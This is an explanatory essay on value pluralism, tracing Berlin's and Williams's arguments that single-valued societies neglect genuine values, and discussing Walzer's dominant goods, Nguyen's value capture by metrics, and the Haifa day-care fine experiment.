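# Value pluralism and the values lost when one value or one objective dominates

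## What value pluralism claims

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that can't be reduced to one another or to some further value. The usual candidates are liberty, justice, loyalty, knowledge and mercy. The rival view, value monism, is that there is one basic value and that everything else is valuable through it. A hedonist, for instance, thinks pleasure is the one basic value, and so has to say that friendship matters only as far as it adds to the pleasure in the world. A pluralist can say that friendship is worth having for its own sake. Pluralists and monists are both talking about genuine values, meaning things that are worth pursuing for their own sake, whatever people believe about them.

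Almost everyone agrees that many different things are good, so pluralists and monists disagree only about whether there is more than one basic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) gives the example of G. E. Moore, a monist who recognised many kinds of goods in everyday choice. He thought that they all have one property, goodness, in varying amounts, and that people compare them by the amount. Blum counts only a few current defenders of monism, though it was the dominant view for most of the history of philosophy.

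### Berlin and Williams

Much of the modern debate goes back to Isaiah Berlin (1909–97). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he saw both revolutions of 1917 as a child in Petrograd, emigrated to Britain in 1921, taught philosophy at Oxford in the 1930s, and turned to the history of ideas after the Second World War. His inaugural lecture as a professor at Oxford, *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), is mostly about political freedom, but its last section contains his best-known statement of pluralism.

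The philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote the introduction to Isaiah Berlin's 1978 collection *Concepts and Categories*, opened his *Conflicts of values* (1981) with a summary of Berlin's position. Values are plural, they can conflict, and they do not reduce to one another, so nobody can conceive of a state in which all conflict has been eliminated without the loss of any value. Williams also argued from pluralism that the more single-valued a society is, the more genuine values it neglects or suppresses.

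In 1994 Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams wrote a joint reply to a critic, the political theorist George Crowder. Williams (1998), in *Berlin, Isaiah (1909–97)*, judged that pluralism might be Berlin's most original contribution to philosophy. There is some doubt about this, because the American philosopher Sterling Lamprecht had defended ethical pluralism under that name in two articles of 1920 and 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the language as so similar that it is hard to believe Lamprecht did not influence Berlin.

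### The belief in a final harmony

Berlin explained pluralism by describing the view he rejected. In *On the Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988, he recalled reading the great moral and political philosophers as a student and finding that they shared three assumptions. They assumed that every genuine question has one true answer and all other answers are errors, that there is a dependable way to find the true answers, and that these answers must be compatible and form a single whole, because one truth cannot contradict another. If these assumptions hold for questions about how to live, there is a perfect life, or a perfect society, in which all true values fit together like the pieces of a jigsaw, even if human beings may be too weak or too ignorant ever to reach it.

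Berlin credited Machiavelli with first shaking his belief in the third assumption. Machiavelli wanted a state on the Roman model, which needs brave and proud citizens and rulers who know how to seize power and use it. He thought that people who live by the Christian virtues of humility and acceptance of suffering cannot build such a state and get trampled. As Berlin read him, Machiavelli said that nobody could combine the two moralities and left his readers to choose, without ever claiming that the Christian virtues were false.

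The third assumption is mistaken because, although true statements about value must be consistent with one another, this does not show that people can have all the valuable things together. "Mercy is worth pursuing" and "strict justice is worth pursuing" may both be true, but mercy and strict justice conflict when a judge has to sentence a person whom strict justice would ruin.

Berlin thought that values are very often incompatible, meaning that they cannot all be fully realised together. His examples include liberty and equality, the demands of genius and the claims of society, and spontaneity and the careful planning on which public welfare depends. An artist may produce a masterpiece by leading a life that makes his family miserable. "Total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs," Berlin said in the 1988 address. A country cannot have both liberty and equality in full, but it can have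 a fair amount of each, and Berlin recommended balancing the two.

Only some incompatibilities are accidental. Crowder contrasts someone who has no time to visit both the library and the cinema on one day with someone who wants the benefits of both single and married life. More time would solve the first problem but not the second, because each life excludes things that make the other worth having.

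Berlin's claim is about conflicts of the second kind, and he supported it in two ways that fit together a little awkwardly. In 1958 he appealed to ordinary experience, which he thought gives no reason to suppose that all good things are reconcilable. Thirty years later he called it a conceptual truth that some great goods cannot live together. He added that if someone describes a perfect world where liberty and equality never clash, the words no longer mean what they mean to us. One can reconcile the two arguments by saying that experience teaches us what these values are, and that their nature makes it impossible to realize them all fully. The argument is strongest where one value partly consists in power over other people, as the liberty of the strong does. It is weaker for knowledge and happiness, which are also on the encyclopedia's list of Berlinian conflicts, because these two seem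 to clash mainly when the facts are painful, and the facts need not be painful.

Someone can accept that values conflict without being a pluralist. Crowder points out that a monist may admit such conflicts and still hold that a single correct formula resolves every one of them. For example, a utilitarian, who judges every policy by the happiness it produces, can grant that more equality requires giving up some liberty, and then work out which mixture of the two produces the most happiness.

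Berlin used "monism" for the whole set of three assumptions. Someone who believed in ten basic values that harmonize perfectly would be a monist in his sense, but a pluralist by the definition at the start of this section. That definition is more useful for following the later debate, although Berlin was attacking the idea that values harmonize as well as the idea that there is only one.

### Two senses of incommensurability

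Berlin's pluralism adds incommensurability to the claim that values conflict. Crowder had described pluralists as believing in conflicts for which there is no "common measure or ranking". Berlin and Williams (1994), in *Pluralism and Liberalism*, accepted this description but pointed out that it conflates two claims.

One claim is that no common unit exists into which amounts of every value can be converted, as utilitarians convert them all into happiness. If there were such a unit, and the just course in some dispute scored 8 and the loyal course 5, justice would win, though loyalty could score higher in another dispute. Once people had the scores, they would not need to think any further about what justice and loyalty are or why they matter. Berlin objected in 1958 that this turns moral decision into something a slide rule could perform.

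The wider claim is that there is no other determinate and general procedure for settling conflicts between values either. Berlin and Williams mention one candidate, a lexical priority rule, which puts values in a strict order. If justice comes first, the smallest gain in justice beats any amount of loyalty, and loyalty matters only between options that are equally just. This rule needs no common unit, so a person could deny that the two values share one and still have a way to settle every conflict between them. Berlin and Williams deny that any such rule exists. When they call values incommensurable, they mean that the values have no common unit of comparison and that no general rule settles every conflict between them.

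The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes weak, moderate and radical versions of incommensurability. On the weak version, values cannot be measured but can be ranked in a fixed hierarchy, which is consistent with a lexical rule. On the moderate version, there is no single scale or principle for comparing values, but people can still compare them case by case. On the radical version, values cannot be compared at all, and a choice between them has no rational basis. Berlin certainly went beyond the weak version. His wording sometimes suggests the radical one, as when he spoke of "plumping" for a value, but the reply he wrote with Williams is plainly moderate.

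Crowder had asked, rhetorically, whether justice is more important than loyalty. Berlin and Williams answer that in a wide variety of cases people should pursue what justice favours at loyalty's expense, but that in other circumstances it may be reasonable to think loyalty more important. They don't describe specific cases, but two examples illustrate the point. If a magistrate finds an old friend in the dock, loyalty is a reason for leniency, but nearly everyone would say that justice should come first. Suppose instead that a man has agreed to divide his free Saturdays evenly among several neighbours who need help, and then his oldest friend falls seriously ill and wants him there for the whole month. The neighbours have a claim in fairness, but many people would think it reasonable for him to go to his friend.

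A rule that always puts justice first gives the expected answer about the magistrate but forbids the man to spend the month at his friend's bedside. A rule that always puts loyalty first allows the month at the bedside but requires the magistrate to let his own friend off. A longer rule could make exceptions for sickbeds and courtrooms. Pluralists expect that there will always be further cases such a rule gets wrong, though two examples cannot prove this.

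Someone may also object that the second case contains no conflict, because true justice never requires what true loyalty forbids. On this view, the neighbours' claim lapses when the friend falls ill. Berlin and Williams say that people who think so "will not have started on the pluralist path at all", which identifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. A better reason to think the conflict is real is that a person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret what they gave up, an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Williams and the philosopher Michael Stocker. The man who goes to his friend may well think he owes the neighbours an apology. If his options had differed only in how much of one thing they offered, and he had taken the larger amount, it is hard to see what he would have to regret. If the values differ, he has lost something that the gain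 does not replace.

### Reason, relativism and disagreement

Crowder inferred in 1994 that, without a rule for choosing between conflicting values, pluralists must regard such choices as "undetermined by reason", so that each person in the end falls back on preference. Berlin and Williams reply that the phrase could mean two things. It could mean that reason does not require the same value to prevail in every case, which they consider obviously true. It could also mean that nothing reasonable can be said in any particular case about which value should prevail, which they consider obviously false.

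Two values can lack a general ranking even when there are good reasons to choose one over the other in a particular case. There may be no general ranking of justice and loyalty, for example, and still be excellent reasons why a magistrate should not favour his friend, reasons which other people can examine and share. Pluralism therefore leaves room for judgement, and Berlin and Williams think such judgements are no less rational than the choice of a priority rule. Their view does not require a uniquely right answer in every case, because it allows that reasoning may settle some conflicts and not others.

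Critics have also taken pluralism for relativism. In the 1988 address, Berlin describes the relativist as someone who prefers coffee, meets someone who prefers champagne, and thinks there is nothing more to say. His pluralist can imagine living a distant way of life, see why its ends are worth pursuing, and still criticise or condemn it. People can pursue many different ends, but only within limits that Berlin calls the human horizon. If he met people who worshipped trees only because they were made of wood, and who could say nothing more about it, he would not know what they meant.

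This distinction is not quite satisfactory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can understand tastes they don't share, as someone who takes coffee with milk can understand a liking for it black. It also reports a sharper contrast from the political theorist Steven Lukes. A relativist makes conflicts of value disappear by assigning each value to the people who hold it, whereas a pluralist thinks that the competing values may bind the same people. The magistrate faces a conflict of the pluralist's kind, because justice and loyalty both have a claim on him rather than belonging to separate cultures.

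Whether values are objective is also a separate question from how many there are. Berlin believed that they are objective, but he didn't make clear what he meant. He may have meant that people do in fact hold certain values, or that human nature makes certain things good for human beings. The first reading risks counting anything that anyone pursues as a value. Only the second offers a way to tell genuine values from things that people merely believe to be values.

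Value pluralism differs from the observation that people disagree. Two hedonists can disagree about whether a tax will make people happier, even though they recognize only one basic value. Conversely, citizens who all cared equally about liberty and equality would still have to give up some of one for the other, and Berlin stressed that values can conflict within a single person. Value pluralism also differs from political pluralism, which concerns how far governments may restrict people who wish to live by their own values. Someone can favour wide toleration without believing that there is more than one basic value. In 1994, Crowder, Berlin and Williams argued about whether value pluralism gives any support to political pluralism.

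## Williams's argument, premise by premise

Williams makes the argument in two sentences near the end of his introduction to Berlin's *Concepts and Categories* (1978), where he explains how pluralism supports Berlin's defence of the liberal society. He begins with what he calls "the obvious point" that if there are "many and competing genuine values", then the closer a society comes to being single-valued, "the more genuine values it neglects or suppresses". He concludes, "More, to this extent, must mean better."

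These sentences are on page xvii of the first edition. According to the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Concordance to Concepts and Categories*, the text of that page begins on page xix of the 1999 impression and on page xxxvi of the 2013 second edition.

In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. There are many genuine values, and they compete with one another.
2. The more single-valued a society is, the more of these values it neglects or suppresses.
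3. A society that neglects or suppresses a genuine value is worse in that respect.
4. So a society that makes room for more genuine values is, to that extent, better.

Williams did not state the claim that neglecting a genuine value makes a society worse, but his conclusion does not follow without it.

Listing the premises goes somewhat against Williams's taste. In their 1994 reply to Crowder, he and Berlin said that neither of them thought such a formal style was the most illuminating way to discuss pluralism and liberalism, and that they expected to learn more from social and historical reality. The list is still useful because some of its steps are close to being true by definition, while others depend on what happens in societies.

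### What the steps claim

The word "genuine" restricts the argument to things worth pursuing for their own sake. A society that adopts racial purity as an ideal alongside knowledge and kindness has one more ideal, but it is not better in any respect. Without the restriction, the argument would favour adding any ideal, however bad. Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs a way to tell genuine values from false ones.

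The argument also depends on the word "competing". If all values fitted together like the pieces of Berlin's jigsaw, a society that devoted itself wholly to justice would get loyalty and mercy along the way and lose nothing. A society devoted to one value loses others only because values conflict. But for the same reason, a society that takes up another value usually has to give up some of what it already had. The argument can therefore only compare societies that all lose something.

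A society neglects a value when nobody attends to it, and suppresses it by preventing people from pursuing it. A town where everyone works double shifts may have no music, although no law forbids it. A town that closes its concert hall and fines the players suppresses music. Both towns lose the same value, but the second also wrongs the people who wanted to play. This wrong would be a reason to object even if the town lost nothing else of value.

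The unstated premise follows fairly directly from the meaning of "genuine value". If music is worth pursuing for its own sake and nobody in a society pursues it, that society lacks something worthwhile. This does not imply that anyone is to blame, since a desert people can hardly help having no seamanship. Williams gave the premise some support earlier in the introduction, where he discusses moral theorists who would abandon loyalty or justice for general utility. He asks what authority tidiness and simplicity could have against concerns that people actually find important. The question is a good challenge to someone who proposes to drop a value people already care about, but it has less force where a society has never known the value. An outsider may see that something is missing there, but nobody is asking the inhabitants to set aside a concern they have.

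The phrase "to this extent" limits the conclusion to one consideration among others. Suppose that one country pursues knowledge, justice and prosperity, and that its neighbour pursues the same three and artistic achievement too. If the countries are otherwise alike, the neighbour is better because it has art, and the argument does not need to assume that variety is good in itself. But the neighbour may have let its courts decline to support its theatres. It is still better as far as art goes, so Williams's conclusion still holds. To judge which country is better overall, someone has to weigh the theatres against the courts, and pluralists deny that there is a common unit for this. Counting values helps even less when neither country's values include all of the other's. A country with five values and a country with four quite different ones are each better in some respects and worse in others.

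In 1994 Crowder objected that diversity and several other values that pluralists appeal to are, by the pluralists' own account, only some values among many. Berlin and Williams could not see why this was an objection. A pluralist who defends diversity has to argue for it more effectively than an opponent can argue for a rival value, such as national unity, but diversity does not have to win every time. They added that people who give such a value overriding importance "may begin to be in trouble with pluralism". Someone who said that a society must always prefer more values, however much safety or justice it loses, would be treating diversity as a super-value, a value placed above all others and used to rank them.

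### Three meanings of "single-valued"

Williams did not define "single-valued". He could have meant that a society pursues only one value, that it lets one value override all the others whenever they conflict, or that it measures all values on one scale. The claim that such a society neglects other values is much easier to defend under some of these meanings than under others.

A city that pursues only military strength neglects music, scholarship and mercy almost by definition. It may still get a little of what it neglects, as when engineers studying fortifications happen to discover a theorem in geometry, but nobody there pursues knowledge for its own sake.

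Williams claims that the more a society "tends to be" single-valued, the more genuine values it neglects. This depends on how one measures single-valuedness. If the measure is the number of values a society pursues, the claim is true by arithmetic. Out of ten genuine values, a city that pursues two neglects eight, and a city that pursues six neglects four. If the measure is the share of effort that goes to the leading value, the claim can be false. Suppose one city spends nine tenths of its effort on defence and spreads the rest over the nine other values, while another divides its effort equally between defence and trade. The first city is more single-valued on this measure, yet it neglects none of the ten values and the second neglects eight. So the claim is secure only if one counts values, and by that count hardly any real society is fully single-valued, since even a garrison raises children,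 settles quarrels and buries its dead with some ceremony.

A more realistic city would allow music and scholarship but sacrifice them whenever they got in the way of military strength. Crowder, in *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism*, similarly describes a monist system as one in which a single value, or a small set of them, overrides the rest. He says that Berlin came upon monism while searching for the intellectual roots of twentieth-century totalitarianism. In his introduction, Williams similarly lists among errors about values the illusion that one value can "override all others and restructure everything". This is some evidence that he had an overriding value in mind when he wrote "single-valued" a page or so later, though he did not connect the two phrases.

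How much such a city neglects depends on how often its values conflict. In a peaceful decade it may lose nothing by keeping an orchestra, but during a siege the musicians have to defend the walls. It also depends on whether the favoured value has a natural limit. If another hour of drill always makes the army slightly stronger, a strict rule that puts strength first leaves no time for anything else, but if drill stops helping after four hours a day, the rule leaves time for other things. None of this follows from the meaning of "override", so someone who wants to show that societies with an overriding value neglect many others has to study actual societies to find out how often the favoured value conflicts with the others and whether people keep up the others in between. Williams cited no evidence of this kind in the introduction.

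A value may also override others in one institution without dominating the whole society. Berlin and Williams accept that simple, public rules settle some conflicts better than individual judgement, particularly in public policy. A city whose courts always put justice before loyalty need not be single-valued, because its families may do the opposite and its universities may put knowledge before both. A society could have many such rules and still leave room for most values.

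The remaining possibility is a city that measures everything in one unit. Its council gives every proposal points, whether for a new watchtower or a season of concerts, and chooses the combination with the highest total. This city may well fund concerts, schools and hospitals as well as towers. Using a common unit does not exclude any value, and the council could neglect fewer values than a neighbouring city that decides everything by judgement. The council's scoring rule is a scalar objective, meaning that it gives each outcome a single number to maximise, and that number can depend on many values or on one.

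A pluralist therefore needs a further argument to show that a common currency leads to neglect. Berlin's objection about the slide rule suggests one. Councillors who look only at the scores stop thinking about justice itself, so in one sense they neglect it even while providing a good deal of it. But this concerns what the councillors think about, and doesn't show that the city's people get less justice.

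A different argument applies if the currency is supposed to be the only thing worth having. If the points stand for pleasure, and the city supports friendship only for the pleasure it brings, then the city ignores any value friendship has apart from pleasure. A hedonist will answer that it has none. The two sides then disagree about whether there are many genuine values, and Williams's argument assumes that there are.

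Williams would certainly have disliked the council's method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) describes his lifelong hostility to utilitarianism and quotes his denial that any ethical theory could "yield a decision procedure for moral reasoning". But his dislike of common currencies does not show that he would have called a society single-valued for using one. He and Berlin separated common currencies from priority rules in their reply to Crowder, but the 1978 introduction does not. His conclusion is best supported if "single-valued" refers to how many values a society actually pursues. If the conclusion is applied to societies with an overriding value or a common currency, it becomes a claim about what such arrangements tend to do, and needs a separate defence.

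### Values that fade in company

Williams qualified the argument as soon as he stated it. He wrote that not all values can be combined, and that some "become very pale in too much pluralistic company". He thought there are logical, psychological and sociological limits on the range of values that one person can seriously respect in a life, or that one society can respect in the lives of its citizens.

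He did not illustrate each limit, but examples are easy to find. A society cannot logically reserve its highest office for one sacred family and also open every office to every citizen. The psychological limits exist because people have only so much time and attention. Someone who tries to be a scholar, a concert pianist and a full-time carer will probably do none of them with the devotion it deserves.

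The sociological limits are perhaps the most interesting, because some values need the cooperation of nearly everyone. In a town where everybody stops work on the same day, everyone shares the quiet. Once half the shops open, the devout can still stay at home, but the shared quiet is gone. The value of the day of rest has faded, though the town has not suppressed it or, since some people still keep the day, entirely neglected it. Williams's later work gives a reason to take this fading seriously. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought that concepts such as brutality and gratitude give the members of a culture real ethical knowledge, and that people lose this knowledge if they lose the concept and its social context. He was describing complete loss, but a value that depends on a shared way of life also seems able to fade gradually.

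Williams gave only one example, equality. Some critics of liberalism deny that liberal equality is real equality, and he suggested that the fading of values is part of what they have in mind. An egalitarian might make this complaint about a country that gives everyone the same legal rights but tolerates large inherited fortunes for the sake of liberty. The country counts equality among its values, but in so diluted a form that the egalitarian hardly recognises it.

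The qualification affects what "more" can mean. Suppose that a society seriously respects six values and then takes up a seventh, which absorbs so much attention that two of the older ones become formalities. The society now has seven official values but seriously respects only five. So it doesn't follow that a society should keep adding values indefinitely. Williams thought that his point still had strength, and this seems right for societies that are well short of the limits. A country that has banned religious worship or let its universities decay probably isn't suffering from having too many values. But he gave no way of telling how close a society is to the limits, so people who think their own society has already passed them can accept everything he wrote.

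Williams made a related concession earlier in the introduction. He wrote that one way to see the point of a value is to understand sympathetically a society that respected it with less competition than it faces today. A reader who wants to know why honour mattered so much may learn more from the poetry of a warrior aristocracy than from a modern city, where honour competes with comfort, profit and fairness. A society with fewer values may therefore realise its favoured value more fully than a society with more. Having fewer values can be better in this respect, which is compatible with Williams's conclusion because he claimed only that having more is better to an extent.

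### The argument from truthfulness

Williams then argued, as "a different kind of consideration", that awareness of the plurality of values is itself good because it is knowledge of a fundamental truth. A society should therefore not have to deny that values it does not favour are real.

Williams directed this argument at people who recommend simplifying our values as a practical improvement. A minister might, for example, admit in private that art and scholarship are worth pursuing, but want schools to raise children to care only about national strength, because a united country would be safer and more contented. If someone objects that the country would lose its art and scholarship, the minister can reply that safety and contentment are worth the loss. Even if that is right, the plan is still open to an objection from truthfulness, because the children would grow up believing that art is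 a waste of time, which the minister knows is false.

It is harder to say what truth the children would be missing. Williams found the answer that there are many values "very blank indeed". It suggests an objective order of values that some societies, notably liberal ones, perceive better than others. He preferred to say that people who recognise the plurality of values understand the deep and creative role that the various values can play in human life, so he spoke more of truthfulness than of truth. A truthful person is prepared to build a life around recognising that each of these values has real and intelligible human significance, and does not dismiss the inconvenient ones as errors or "poor expressions of human nature".

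Williams thought that people could have learned this about human nature only through history, and that to build a life in any other way "would now be an evasion". The word "now" limits the charge. It applies to a modern government that knows of other ways of life and teaches its citizens that those ways are worthless, but not to an isolated village that has only ever known one. Williams regarded intense awareness of conflicting values as a feature of some ages, including his own, so his argument applies mainly to present-day societies that simplify their values and much less to those of the distant past.

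The arguments from neglect and from truthfulness can lead to different verdicts on the same society. The people of a besieged city may pursue only defence while saying openly that music and learning matter and that they long to return to them. They neglect many values without denying that those values matter. A prosperous city may support music, learning and friendship generously while its schools teach that these matter only for the pleasure they give. If pluralism is true, its citizens have a false belief about everything they support. Truthfulness can therefore be a ground for criticising a society with a single currency even when it neglects no value. The criticism fails if the currency is merely a method of accounting and nobody claims that it is what makes concerts and courts worth having.

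The teachers in the prosperous city may be sincere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams named sincerity and accuracy in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) as the virtues that correspond to truthfulness and truth. Hedonist teachers who believe what they teach have sincerity, but they lack accuracy if pluralists are right. A critic who also accused them of evasion would have to show that they had understood the case for other values and ignored it. The argument is therefore more effective against the minister, who knows better, than against a convinced monist, who must first be persuaded that pluralism is true.

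Pluralists also have to treat truthfulness as one value among others, so they cannot claim that it always prevails. How much weight it deserves depends partly on whether it is valuable for its own sake. Williams argued in 2002 that it is, and that every human society needs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a difficulty, since his explanation of how truthfulness came to be a value refers only to what it accomplishes. If truthfulness is valuable for its own sake, the minister must also justify the loss of truthfulness. If its worth lies entirely in its effects, the minister can say that a simpler outlook has better effects here, and the dispute returns to whether safety and contentment are worth the loss of art and scholarship.

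## How a dominant value displaces others

Williams wrote of values that a society neglects or suppresses. People can also knowingly sacrifice a value when it conflicts with something else, or forget it so completely that they no longer have the concept.

Hospitality to strangers could be lost in any of these ways. In one mountain village, people who have always taken in travellers bar their doors during an epidemic, knowingly sacrificing hospitality to safety. In the next valley, people never decided against hospitality, but they neglect it because they have taken on so much paid work that nobody has a spare evening or a bed made up. Across the border, the government suppresses it by forbidding anyone to lodge a foreigner. On the coast, after a century of hotels, people have forgotten it. They may be kind to a traveller and will rent him a room, but they no longer have the idea that a stranger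 at the door has a claim on the household.

Some of these losses are easier to undo than others. When the epidemic ends, the villagers can open their doors again, and they may feel they owe something to the people they turned away (philosophers dispute whether a monist can explain such regret). The busy people in the next valley would probably recognise what they had neglected if a visitor mentioned it. Across the border, some households will hide guests in the barn despite the government's ban. On the coast, people have forgotten the value, so nobody regrets its loss or practises it in secret. That makes forgetting the hardest loss to repair, and the hardest for the people affected to notice. One loss can also turn into another. If the ban lasts three generations, the grandchildren may no longer know what it was meant to prevent.

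A society that honours many values will sacrifice some of them all the time, because it has more values that can conflict, so knowing sacrifice alone doesn't show that a society is single-valued. But pluralists do distrust sacrifices made for the sake of a final harmony. Crowder (2017), in *The Philosophy of History*, explains Berlin's view that if people believe history will end in a society where every genuine good is realised, no sacrifice seems too great to reach it. Crowder applies this to the Soviet Revolution. He says Berlin shared its aim of ending exploitation but rejected its picture of a perfected society without conflict. The revolutionaries knew that they were sacrificing things of value, but on the pluralist view they were wrong to expect that the new society would restore them all.

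### Loss that no society can avoid

In *Conflicts of values*, Williams endorsed Berlin's claim that nobody could remove all conflict between values without losing some value. For example, a government could end the conflict between liberty and equality by ceasing to care about liberty, but its people would then lose liberty.

The American philosopher John Rawls drew a similar conclusion about societies in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Citing Berlin, he wrote that "there is no social world without loss". He meant that every society, even a just one, excludes some ways of life that realise fundamental values in special ways. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state and persecuting its rivals will die out where everyone has liberty of conscience. Other ways of life, though legal, may lose their followers because the surrounding culture doesn't suit them. Rawls thought that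 people may reasonably regret such losses, but that the losses do not by themselves make a society unjust.

Since every society loses some values, Williams can object to a single-valued society only for losing more than it must. The clearest case is a society that could have more of one value without having less of any other. If the mountain village keeps its doors barred for ten years after the epidemic, the villagers give up hospitality without becoming any safer.

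Most cases are less clear. If the villagers had opened their doors a month earlier, they would have sheltered some travellers and perhaps caught some infections. A critic who says they lost more hospitality than they had to must argue that the extra safety was not worth turning those travellers away. So a critic who accuses a society of needless loss must either point to plain waste or argue about what was worth giving up.

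In *Conflicts of values*, Williams worried that a pluralist might become a "rueful spectator" of political change. Some of that change comes from people who make more exclusive claims for their values than a pluralist would accept, but some comes from forces that have nothing to do with values. A society could therefore lose many values without anyone arguing that only one matters. Two later writers describe how this might happen, one through the power of money and the other through the appeal of scores.

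### Goods that command other goods

The political theorist Michael Walzer calls a good dominant if having it lets people command a wide range of other goods. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argues that different goods should be distributed on different grounds, with medical care going to people who are ill, public office to people who are qualified, and prizes to people who have earned them. Money is dominant when it can buy all three. Physical strength, noble birth and religious office have been dominant in other times and places.

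One of Walzer's cases is the town of Pullman, near Chicago. George Pullman, who manufactured railway sleeping cars, built it in the 1880s for his workers. He owned the houses and public buildings as well as the factory, and he decided how people might live there without being elected. In 1898 the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered his company to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing. Walzer objects to Pullman's power over the town rather than to his wealth as such. He argues that owning a factory does not qualify someone to govern a town, and that Pullman's money gave him political power he should have had to seek from the citizens.

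Walzer distinguishes dominance from monopoly, which exists when one person or group holds a good against all rivals. Someone who objected only to monopoly might divide the money equally and leave everything for sale. Walzer thinks that trade would soon make people's fortunes unequal again unless the state kept intervening, in which case people would fight for control of the state. He would rather limit what money can buy, so that some people could be richer than others without also getting better medical care or more political power.

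A good can be dominant without being valued above all others. Money is dominant only because people still want the other goods it can buy. A man who bribes his way into a judgeship may think the judgeship far more important than the money. When judgeships are bought, people still admire judges, but knowledge of the law is no longer the reason for giving someone the office, so the town gets less justice. Dominance can also lead indirectly to neglect. If money can buy every other good, even a person who cares only about music has a reason to earn first and play later, and many people never get around to playing.

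Walzer's test works best while people still remember what an office was for, because he holds that the proper way to distribute a good depends on what the members of a society understand that good to be. If everyone came to regard judgeships as things to buy, like houses, selling them would no longer violate his principle. Someone who thinks values are objective would say that this society had lost something and then forgotten it.

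### Scores that replace the values they measure

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for a change in people's values themselves. His most recent account of it, the book *The Score* (January 2026), opens with his own career. According to 99% Invisible's podcast page about the book, nobody told him to care about his profession's rankings, but everybody around him talked in those terms, and he began to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing the list. He became so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left the profession after ten years. In an interview with Science Friday, he described a drift from mostly ignoring the scores and thinking about the interesting questions to caring about the metric directly.

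Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives three conditions for value capture. First, a person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or still forming. Second, their surroundings offer an explicit, simplified version of some value, often a number. Third, they adopt this version unchanged, and it becomes their main source of reasons for acting in that part of life. His opening example is a couple on a long European holiday who would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and who cancelled dinners with a friend when they had not reached the daily target on their fitness trackers. He doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

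A person can use a number without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel well and move easily may decide to aim at ten thousand steps a day, because a vague goal is hard to act on in a busy week. If she asks after a few months whether she feels better, and drops the target if she doesn't, she is still guided by her fuller idea of health. People whose values have been captured skip this review or do it by checking the number again. Nguyen adds that a captured person may still describe his values in the old words. An academic can sincerely say that he cares about truth and understanding, yet judge every article he writes by its citations and neglect truth whenever he decides what to work on.

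His main example of an institution is American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied before and after the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank them. Some schools had concentrated on legal research, some on corporate law, and others on serving poor local communities. Applicants had to find out about these differences and ask themselves what they wanted from a legal career. The ranking formula gave the most weight to incoming students' grades and test scores and to graduates' employment. Schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the rankings and quickly lost donations and applicants, and most schools gave up their missions.

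Nguyen distinguishes the rankings' effect on law schools from their effect on applicants. An administrator who cared as much as ever about the local poor might still have chased the rankings because the school needed the money. That administrator would be responding to incentives, and the situation resembles dominance in Walzer's sense, since a high rank brought a school donations, students and reputation. But most of the applicants Espeland and Sauder studied seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake and to assume that the aim was to get into the "best" school. This evidence is weaker because it comes from online discussions, whose participants may be unusually interested in rank. It is also hard to tell whether an applicant has stopped caring about anything but rank or has worked out what employers look for.

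The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life, comes closer to separating the two. Nguyen, citing the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, writes that the committee responsible published the index with a long report in which it called the index a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very concerned with their rank, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. They may still have wanted the prestige, which is also an incentive.

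Nguyen also explains why some values are more likely to drop out than others. An institution needs measures that stay the same from year to year and that people in different offices can apply without knowing the local circumstances. A step count meets these requirements, unlike the calm of paddling a canoe across a lake. If this is right, people who adopt institutional measures as their values will tend to lose the things that are hardest to count. Nguyen accepts that capture has benefits, such as motivation and a clear sense of progress, and that these sometimes outweigh what is lost. Capture is also limited in scope, because his definition applies to one domain of life at a time, so a lawyer who cares only about rank at work may still be a generous friend. The example of the couple on holiday shows that a measure can spread from exercise to other domains, such as art and friendship, but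 not how often this happens.

### A fine for late parents

The most famous evidence that a price can displace another motive comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents were late a teacher had to wait with the child. The contract that parents signed did not mention a penalty for lateness.

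For four weeks research assistants recorded how many parents came late. Then six centres, chosen at random, put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four centres never had a fine. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, and a parking fine was 75 shekels. The six centres added the fines to the monthly bill, and the money went to the owner rather than to the teacher who had waited. After twelve weeks they cancelled the fine without explanation, and the assistants kept recording for another four weeks.

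The averages below, per centre and week, are worked out from the figures that Gneezy and Rustichini give for each centre.

| Late collections per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, fine cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high when the fine ended. The small further rise in the last four weeks was not statistically significant. A centre had about 34 children and opened five days a week, so even in that last period parents collected roughly nine children in ten on time.

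The explanation people usually remember from Gneezy and Rustichini is about social norms. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher who waited as generous and felt they should not abuse her patience. Once lateness had a price, they saw the waiting as a service and bought as much of it as they found convenient. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, that once something becomes a commodity, it remains one. If this explanation is right, the price displaced parents' consideration for the teachers, and removing the price did not restore it, at least not within four weeks.

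Gneezy and Rustichini also give an explanation in which nobody's values change. On this account, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and may have feared that the manager would expel their child. They inferred from the fine that she was lenient and that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they would face. Cancelling the fine did not make her look any stricter, so parents went on coming late. Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot rule out either explanation with their data.

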